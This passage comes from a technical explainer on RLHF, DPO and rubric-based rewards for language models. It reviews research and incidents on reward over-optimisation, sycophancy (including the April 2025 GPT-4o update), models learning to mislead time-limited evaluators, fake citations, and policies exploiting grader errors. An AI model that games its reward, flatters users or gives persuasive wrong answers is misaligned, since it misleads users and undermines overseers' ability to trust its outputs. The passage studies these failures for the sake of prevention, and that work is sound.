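| Best of 16 | Under 0.1% | 97% |

SFT reproduces an error as often as annotators make it. Optimising against the reward model makes the error rarer if annotators recognise it and more common if they don't, and stronger optimisation increases either effect. Annotators can also make different errors when judging answers than when writing them. For example, someone may choose a wrong answer they would never have written because a model worded it well.

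### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target in one step. They rearranged the solution above to express the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a set of scores. An answer that the policy favours more than the reference model does has a high implied score. Z(x) is nearly impossible to calculate for real text because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the implied scores into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r:

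loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

At the start of training, the policy matches the reference model, so all implied scores are equal and each pair has a loss of 0.69. With the 51/46/2 policy at β = 1, B's implied score leads A's by 1 and A's leads C's by 2, the same gaps as in the reward model's scores. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, training could cause the model's text to degenerate.

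DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample new answers during training, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

This saving has a drawback, because DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the recorded pairs. Suppose that B is the chosen answer and C the rejected one, and that training lowers B's probability from 20% to 10% and C's from 20% to 1%. The loss falls sharply because C has dropped much further than B, even though B has also become less likely. The 29 percentage points they lost went to answers outside this pair. A reward model could at least score those answers, but DPO never generates them during training.

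### Higher scores and worse answers

Optimisation can go wrong even if annotators make no mistakes, because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and will overrate some answers. Over-optimisation is the point at which the reward model's score keeps rising but real quality levels off or falls.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a policy against each one and checked the results with the gold model.

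As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

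Gao and colleagues propose two main explanations, the first of which is noise in the scores. If a score is the true quality plus random error, selecting high-scoring answers also selects for errors that raise the score. When quality and error vary equally, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. But such simple noise would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. They attribute the fall mostly to the second explanation, which is that some answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better on average in the comparisons, and the reward model might then favour length well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

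More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, although current ones start from much stronger language models and may need fewer. Making the policy larger didn't reduce the problem or make it worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

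Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this effect again with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers per prompt.

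The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model and 97% for the largest. It also fitted fairly well when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest model, however, the tests could not distinguish this formula from one without the square root.

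According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 permits about as much extra divergence as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A developer who optimises harder without collecting more data risks over-optimisation, but some of the data is wasted if the developer collects much more and doesn't optimise harder. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule by selecting and reweighting existing answers, without human labels or training a policy, so the exact relationship may differ in real post-training.

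DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Three ways to limit over-optimisation

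Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Meta did for each version of Llama 2, addresses the cause directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction.

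A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it may only have the same effect as stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score whether or not training had used a penalty. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer still has to find the right stopping point, for example by having people compare versions of the policy saved at different stages. A strong penalty also blocks useful changes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that when comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a penalty so strong that DPO could not correct errors learned in SFT.

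The developer can also train several reward models and optimise their average or lowest score. This helps when the models score unfamiliar answers differently, because an answer has to score well with all of them. But reward models trained on similar data also share mistakes. If the annotators believe answer C, every reward model trained on their comparisons will probably score it highly. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

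### Agreement with the user

Gao and colleagues' gold model was right by definition, so their experiments left out errors that come from the annotators. A common example is sycophancy, where a model affirms what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Annotators may reward this because agreement feels supportive or because they share the belief.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy more common. When a prompt contains a false belief, the reference model's answers can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Ideal penalised training raises the share of agreeing answers exactly when the average of exp(r / β) is higher for them than for the corrections, where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, the share rises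 when the agreeing answers have the higher average score.

With a weak penalty, a few extreme scores can determine the result. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 8. Corrections score much higher on average, and at β = 5 the model agrees slightly less often, 46% of the time. Weakening the penalty to β = 1 raises this to 92%. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

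The size of the shift also depends on the reference model. If that model almost never agrees with the user's false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. Demonstrations that teach a model to correct users could therefore limit the damage from later training on comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts.

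They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the summer example, suppose the user has said that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, and the fooled annotators' scores are 2, 3 and 4. At β = 1, subtracting 1.64 from C's score brings its share down from 56% to the original 20%. The correction stops training from making the error more common but does not remove it. It also depends on software that reliably recognises agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that software's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

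Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that reward models would be less sycophantic if someone other than the prompt's writer judged the answers, but they did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This problem affected ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

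According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

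A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score it 1.5 points below. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.25. If each has half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25, and optimisation then pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

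OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests were generally good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. But the trial, much like the new reward signal, measured whether users liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to finding cases in which they liked bad ones. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because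 of the positive user results, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. This gives its expert testers more influence over the release decision but doesn't by itself change the training signals.

### Convincing people who have little time

Besides flattering people, a policy can exploit their lack of time to check its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with reading-based questions and programming tasks. The researchers knew the right answers, but the human evaluators had limited time. After ordinary RLHF, the models became better at convincing the evaluators without becoming better at the tasks. The researchers had not trained the models to deceive anyone, but persuasive wrong answers earned high rewards.

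The researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward to find out whether the original reward was responsible. The model earned a reward on a question only if its answer was correct, and on a programming task only if its code passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure about the model's answers.

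The researchers conclude that the first models learned to exploit human weaknesses because the reward was imperfect. The second experiment supports this, but also shows that rewarding correctness alone does not produce answers people can readily trust. A doctor may reasonably ignore a correct diagnosis if it is poorly explained. Developers therefore need judges who reward clear explanations and can tell when they are wrong.

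Citations pose the same problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that somebody has to check the sources to tell an answer that is really sourced from one that only looks sourced, and that collectors of preference data tend to skip this step because it is expensive. An annotator with two minutes per item will probably prefer the answer with five references, even if three of them don't exist.

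Experts help if they recognise a false claim at once, but an expert without time to look up a reference is in much the same position as anyone else. Checking tools made human labels much more useful in the Skywork project, and they may matter as much as credentials. Developers can also pay annotators for the time to run code or open a reference. Collecting new comparisons or adding reward models would do little, because annotators under the same time pressure would make the same mistakes.

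### Less varied answers

Optimisation also narrows the range of answers a model gives. Some narrowing is intended, since the model should stop giving answer C. But a weak penalty also removes good answers that score slightly below the best one. At β = 0.1, the policy would give answer B, the torch explanation, more than 99.9% of the time, so a user who asked for a different explanation would almost certainly get the same one again.

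If two jokes have equal scores, ideal penalised training keeps them in their original proportions. If one scores 0.2 higher, which corresponds to only 55% of annotators preferring it, then at β = 0.05 training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by 55. A small difference in taste, or in which comparisons the developer happened to collect, can therefore determine which joke users hear.

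Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made models' outputs less varied than SFT did. Lambert's RLHF Book cites the same work as showing that RLHF's effects carry over better to new kinds of task. A developer may accept less varied answers to medical questions in exchange for reliability, but would probably not want the same trade for fiction or brainstorming.

The loss of variety also affects later training. Comparisons are informative only if the answers differ, and sixteen samples from a policy that almost always writes B give an annotator nearly nothing to rank. Where people's preferences differ, optimisation can also remove the answer that a minority prefers. If 27% of annotators always prefer the plain explanation A, a weakly penalised policy will still give everyone B.

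A stronger penalty preserves more of the reference model's variety, but also more of its errors. Jiang and colleagues describe training that rewards variety directly by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. In the summer example, entropy falls from 0.95 after SFT to 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.61 at β = 0.5. They also describe a more selective method that limits training on the few tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. Neither method distinguishes useful alternatives from mistakes, so a bonus large enough to bring back answer A would also make answer C somewhat more likely.

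## Expert-written scoring criteria as a reward

A ranking leaves out the annotator's reasons, so developers now often pay experts to write them down. The expert writes a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A second language model, the grader, can then use that one rubric to score every answer the policy writes to the prompt.

Katya's first project at Mercor was work of this kind. According to the report 科技迷M published, some contractors write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and others apply them to chatbot answers or write ideal answers that satisfy them. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for tasks their model fails, so the contractor must first invent a "stumper", a request the model can't answer well.

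### Writing and testing the criteria

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI write rubrics. The expert reads several model answers to the prompt, then restates what the user wants and why. For example, if a user summarises a Spanish economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish, a criterion that took the request literally would reward a beginner's vocabulary list. Each criterion should test the smallest meaningful unit, and each rubric has 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

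The expert also tests the grader. She marks a reference answer by hand and checks that the grader reaches the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks that it does. In one case, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as a violation, so the criterion's author had to define alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants. When a criterion concerns a fact, the expert includes the correct answer in it so that the grader does not have to supply it.

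Some teams use much less expert time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment company Vanguard on a model that rewrites search queries. Experts labeled about 100 rewrites and explained their labels. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria that apply to every query, and checked the grader's scores against the experts' labels before training.

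### Two answers scored by hand

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 68 and has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. Should I give him an aspirin?" A cardiologist might write the five criteria in the table below. The policy gives two answers:

- **Answer A:** "Call an ambulance now, because this could be a heart attack. While you wait, he can chew an aspirin, unless he is allergic to it or a doctor has told him to avoid it."
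- **Answer B:** "This could be a heart attack, and aspirin can help. Let him rest for ten minutes. If the pain hasn't gone, call an ambulance instead of driving him yourself."

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance immediately | +10 | Yes | No |
| Says he can chew an aspirin, unless he is allergic or has been told to avoid it | +6 | Yes | No |
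| Tells the user not to drive him to hospital | +3 | No | Yes |
| Says this may be a heart attack | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | No | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (points for good criteria met + size of the penalties avoided) ÷ (sum of all points, ignoring signs)

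Answer A scores (10 + 6 + 3 + 8)/30, or 0.90. Answer B scores (3 + 3)/30, or 0.20. Unlike a ranking, the rubric also shows that delay is B's worst fault.

### From scores to training

Many of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

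advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their advantages are about 1.1, 0.7, −0.4 and −1.5. If all four have the same score, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

This makes partial credit useful. With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, scores varied within 44% of groups under the graded reward and within 6.5% under a pass-or-fail one. The graded reward improved search results by up to 6%. That gain can't be credited to the experts' criteria alone, because the reward mixed the rubric score with an automatic check of what the search had found, and the experiment used a public set of general questions instead of financial ones.

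### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large public set of expert rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Mehta and colleagues report 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, communication and awareness of context. HealthBench is a test, but other researchers have used its rubrics for training.

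The usefulness of expert-written criteria as a reward depends on whether an AI grader applies them as a physician would. OpenAI released physicians' verdicts for checking this, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, used 52 of the same cases. It measured agreement with balanced F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing scores about 0.5. The AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. Mahmoud and colleagues report 0.794 to 0.813 for three newer models against human experts in medicine and science, but on different material.

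The graders thus come close to the physicians' own level of agreement, which is not very high. When two physicians applied the Japanese version's criteria, they gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. Their total scores differed by an average of 0.235 over 78 cases. A difference that large would not reverse the order of answers A and B, but it could easily reverse the order of two answers of similar quality.

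### What training on rubrics has gained

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their main baselines also used an AI judge, but without a rubric. In one, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. In the other, it first compared the answer with a reference answer. Training on rubrics beat the first baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its advantage over the second baseline was small.

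AI models wrote the rubrics in those main experiments. To compare them with human-written rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
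| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Basing the AI-written rubrics on expert reference answers added 3.9 points, but the physicians' rubrics did no better than these. A developer with good reference answers may therefore not need experts to write the rubrics as well, at least for a small model like this one.

The comparison with the rubric-free baselines is less reliable. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours policies trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked better than it was. That objection does not apply to the multiple-choice results.

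Later projects report gains from rubrics that experts played a larger part in writing. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. One physician revised each draft and another audited the changes. Training on the revised rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five minutes and $2 per question. Surge AI's experts wrote their rubrics from scratch. After training on 1,000 prompts, the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met on new prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests of instruction following rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Surge sells expert data, so it has an interest in this result.

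AI-written rubrics are also improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Handshake AI method whose scores agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% more closely than the best rival method's did. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general intent of human rubrics but missed much of their detail and clinical grounding. Gunjal and colleagues' table is a reason to be cautious about these comparisons, because a rubric can differ from an expert's and still train a policy equally well.

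None of these results shows that rubrics train a better policy than rankings do. Gunjal and colleagues' baselines did not include a reward model fitted to rankings. *Open Rubric System* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. It reports that rubric-based judgements matched human preferences more often than strong reward models did on four benchmarks. But its criteria came from a general rubric adapted to each pair of answers, and success on such benchmarks does not reliably predict how well a reward will train a policy. A direct test would have the same experts rank answers and write criteria for the same prompts, then train one policy on the rankings and another on the criteria.

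### Criteria that reward saying more

Suppose an answer C repeats answer A, adds "Don't drive him yourself", and continues with five paragraphs about heart disease, including a false claim that a normal pulse rules out a heart attack. C meets every good criterion and avoids the penalty, so it scores 1.00, higher than A. Experts can list what an answer should contain much more easily than they can list everything it should leave out.

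Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in training. They trained a Qwen model on medical prompts with a reliable grader, then had three of the strongest models of early 2026 compare its answers with those from before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they could not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

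About 90% of the points in these AI-generated rubrics were for including something. By the same classification, 76% of the points in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also reward inclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. They did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric would remove the problem.

Training on rubrics does not always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written rubrics cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 425, perhaps because the original model was already wordy. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that graders reward coverage rather than length itself. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but models that usually wrote about 520 characters averaged 0.868, while those that wrote about 230 averaged 0.875. However, nobody had trained those models against the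 grader, and answer C would beat A even with a grader that ignored length.

A developer can also penalize length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test, deducts 0.0000294 from the score for each character beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses about 0.09. In the paper's own sample, answers under 2,000 characters still had the lowest rubric scores because they left out required points. The penalty discourages padding but not short false claims.

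### Grader errors that the policy learns

A careless grader might give answer B credit for saying to call an ambulance, although B says to wait first, and for the aspirin advice, although B leaves out the exceptions. These two errors would raise B's score from 0.20 to 0.73. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks on a criterion whose content is missing from the answer.

To measure how much a policy exploits such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training grader had newly begun to mark as met. They counted how many of these all three of their stronger judges rejected:

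| Training grader | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both graders sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answers had not made, or accepted content that was merely on the same topic. The better grader made about one-seventh as many of these errors.

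In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on HealthBench and, in some runs, deliberately biased the reward by adding a bonus for a particular habit. The model's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for praising its own answer. On another dataset, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116 but did not begin exploiting one for self-praise until step 478. The words had appeared slightly more often in good answers from the start, so ordinary training reinforced them too. This suggests that a policy exploits a bias sooner when the rewarded habit already accompanies good answers, which also makes the bias hard to notice.

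A better grader is the remedy with the clearest measured benefit, but it costs more. A developer who cannot afford one can at least stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two narrows as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. When the policy was trained with the weaker grader, that grader's own scores did not reveal this peak.

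In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. Removing 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best and kept scores on the training domain close to normal. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Dropout would not stop answer C, because no criterion covers its false claim.

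### Qualities that experts cannot list

*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that any list of criteria fixed in advance will miss merits that its author did not anticipate. An editor may also know that a paragraph is dull without being able to state a rule it breaks. A ranking can record that judgement without an explanation.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tried to measure how much a list of criteria misses. The researchers compared predictions from stated criteria with those of a model trained on the preferences. The trained model predicted better, and the gap grew with more data while the predictions from criteria stopped improving. But no expert in the field wrote a rubric for the study, and an AI judge applied the criteria, so part of the gap may come from poor criteria or poor grading.

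One response is to learn the criteria from expert work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) has a model continue the openings of passages by skilled writers. It then trains a rubric writer to find criteria that score the writers' own continuations above the model's, trains the policy on those criteria, and repeats the process until no difference remains. Some criteria may detect signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality.

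A model can also learn to write scoring criteria from preference rankings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) rewarded a model for writing rubrics that agreed with people's choices between research reports. The rubrics correctly predicted new choices 64.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the reward was an AI judge's opinion of the rubric. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the rubrics still missed much of what people preferred.

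### Disagreement over weights

Suppose answer D tells the user to call an ambulance, warns of a heart attack and says not to drive, but leaves out aspirin. Under the cardiologist's points, it scores 0.80, less than A's 0.90. Another doctor might prefer to leave aspirin to the ambulance service, and so give 2 points for the aspirin advice and 5 for the advice not to drive. D would then score 0.93 and A 0.82. The two doctors would therefore train the policy towards different answers, even though they agree on every criterion and every verdict.

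Experts in different fields also weight criteria differently. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, the highest and lowest weights are more common in law.

Weights may matter less on average than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their AI-written rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. They got their best overall results by giving the grader all the criteria at once and asking for a single score. This avoids the need to choose exact weights, but it hides how the grader balanced the criteria.

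*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead learns from preference pairs how much weight to give each criterion, so the weights depend on whose preferences the developer collects. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, three physicians compared each pair of answers, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs. Weights fitted to the majority's choices would leave out the dissenting physician's preference, as a reward model does.

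## Dividing effort between demonstrations and rankings

A developer with a fixed annotation budget has to divide it between having people write answers (demonstrations) and having them judge the model's answers (comparisons). Comparisons usually cost less, but the difference can be small when annotators check what they read. In 2021, OpenAI paid contractors for both while training a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) reports that a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. Comparisons took that long because annotators had to judge whether the references supported the claims. At those speeds and $250 an hour, the rate Meta's researchers offered experts at Surge AI, $500,000 would buy 8,000 demonstrations or 12,000 comparisons.

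### Splitting up to 20,000 examples

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) looked for the best split in more than 1,000 training runs. They used Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics. For each task they fixed a total of between 100 and 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of that total, and the rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO after SFT.

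With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did best. With larger budgets, the models generally improved as the share of comparisons rose. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Spending nothing on demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each of several models to find out why. The base model often replied with only a word or phrase, even when instructed to reason in steps. DPO on the base model produced some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the required format or improve the results much. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, which rarely showed its working. Weakening the penalty helped slightly.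 Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first helped far more, because the reference model then already wrote in steps. Mathematics scores rose by 15% to 20%.

The gains from comparisons were not equally large everywhere. In mathematics, even the best split improved only modestly on spending everything on demonstrations.

The main analysis counts examples and so assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. In the mathematics data, which GPT-4o produced, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They summarise these as a demonstration-to-comparison cost ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, although the dollar figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. They also recalculated the results at other prices, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a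 comparison to one costing a fifth as much. At most prices, the better choice was to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. SFT alone was better only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper.

These results are a starting point, but the study's design limits how far they apply to a laboratory hiring experts. The researchers used DPO and a similar method on comparisons recorded in advance, so they did not test a reward model or new comparisons of the policy's latest answers. GPT-4o wrote some of the data and judged the summaries and the helpful answers. Each model was trained on one skill at a time, and none had more than 10 billion parameters. The researchers also counted prompts as free, but an expert may spend longer writing a prompt that the model fails on than answering it.

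### When demonstrations stop paying

Because SFT imitates the annotators, it helps less as the model's answers approach theirs in quality. A developer can check for this by having people compare the model's and the annotators' answers to the same new prompts.

Meta did something similar for Llama 2's chat model. Its researchers started with millions of public examples but got notably better results from several thousand careful ones bought from vendors. They then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the resulting model and were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its annotators to comparisons, eventually collecting about 51 comparisons for every demonstration.

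Meta did not publish how often reviewers preferred the model's answers, and with 180 examples, an even split would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Meta also found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models. A model that matches one vendor's writers may therefore still improve a lot with demonstrations from better writers.

Nakano and colleagues needed demonstrations first to train WebGPT, because a base model has not learned the commands for searching and clicking. They collected 6,209 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 21,548 comparisons, most of them for training a reward model. Their best system used best-of-n sampling, with the reward model choosing among 64 answers from the SFT model. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The judges used the same criteria as the people who supplied the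 training comparisons, which probably favoured the system, but the demonstrators had also followed very similar criteria.

Nakano and colleagues argue that a model trained only by imitation would not be expected to beat its demonstrators more than 50% of the time, although it could do so by making fewer careless mistakes than people do. The SFT model probably fell well short of 50%. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's 68% of the time. If these preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, the SFT model would have beaten its demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

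More demonstrations could therefore have helped, but comparisons seem to have improved the model with less annotator time. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score by about 0.13, enough for people to prefer the new answers about 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model produced answers that people preferred to the SFT model's 58% of the time, a gain of about 0.32 on the same scale. If the trend continued, matching that gain would have taken 5.6 times as many demonstrations, or about 7,100 more hours of writing. All the comparisons took about 3,600 hours. This estimate extends a trend well beyond the data, and better tuning of SFT had already closed much of the initial gap. Still, it suggests that a developer may want to switch to comparisons before the model matches its annotators.

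### Professionals against current models

OpenAI used HealthBench to test how much physicians could improve a model's medical answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while the answers physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians.

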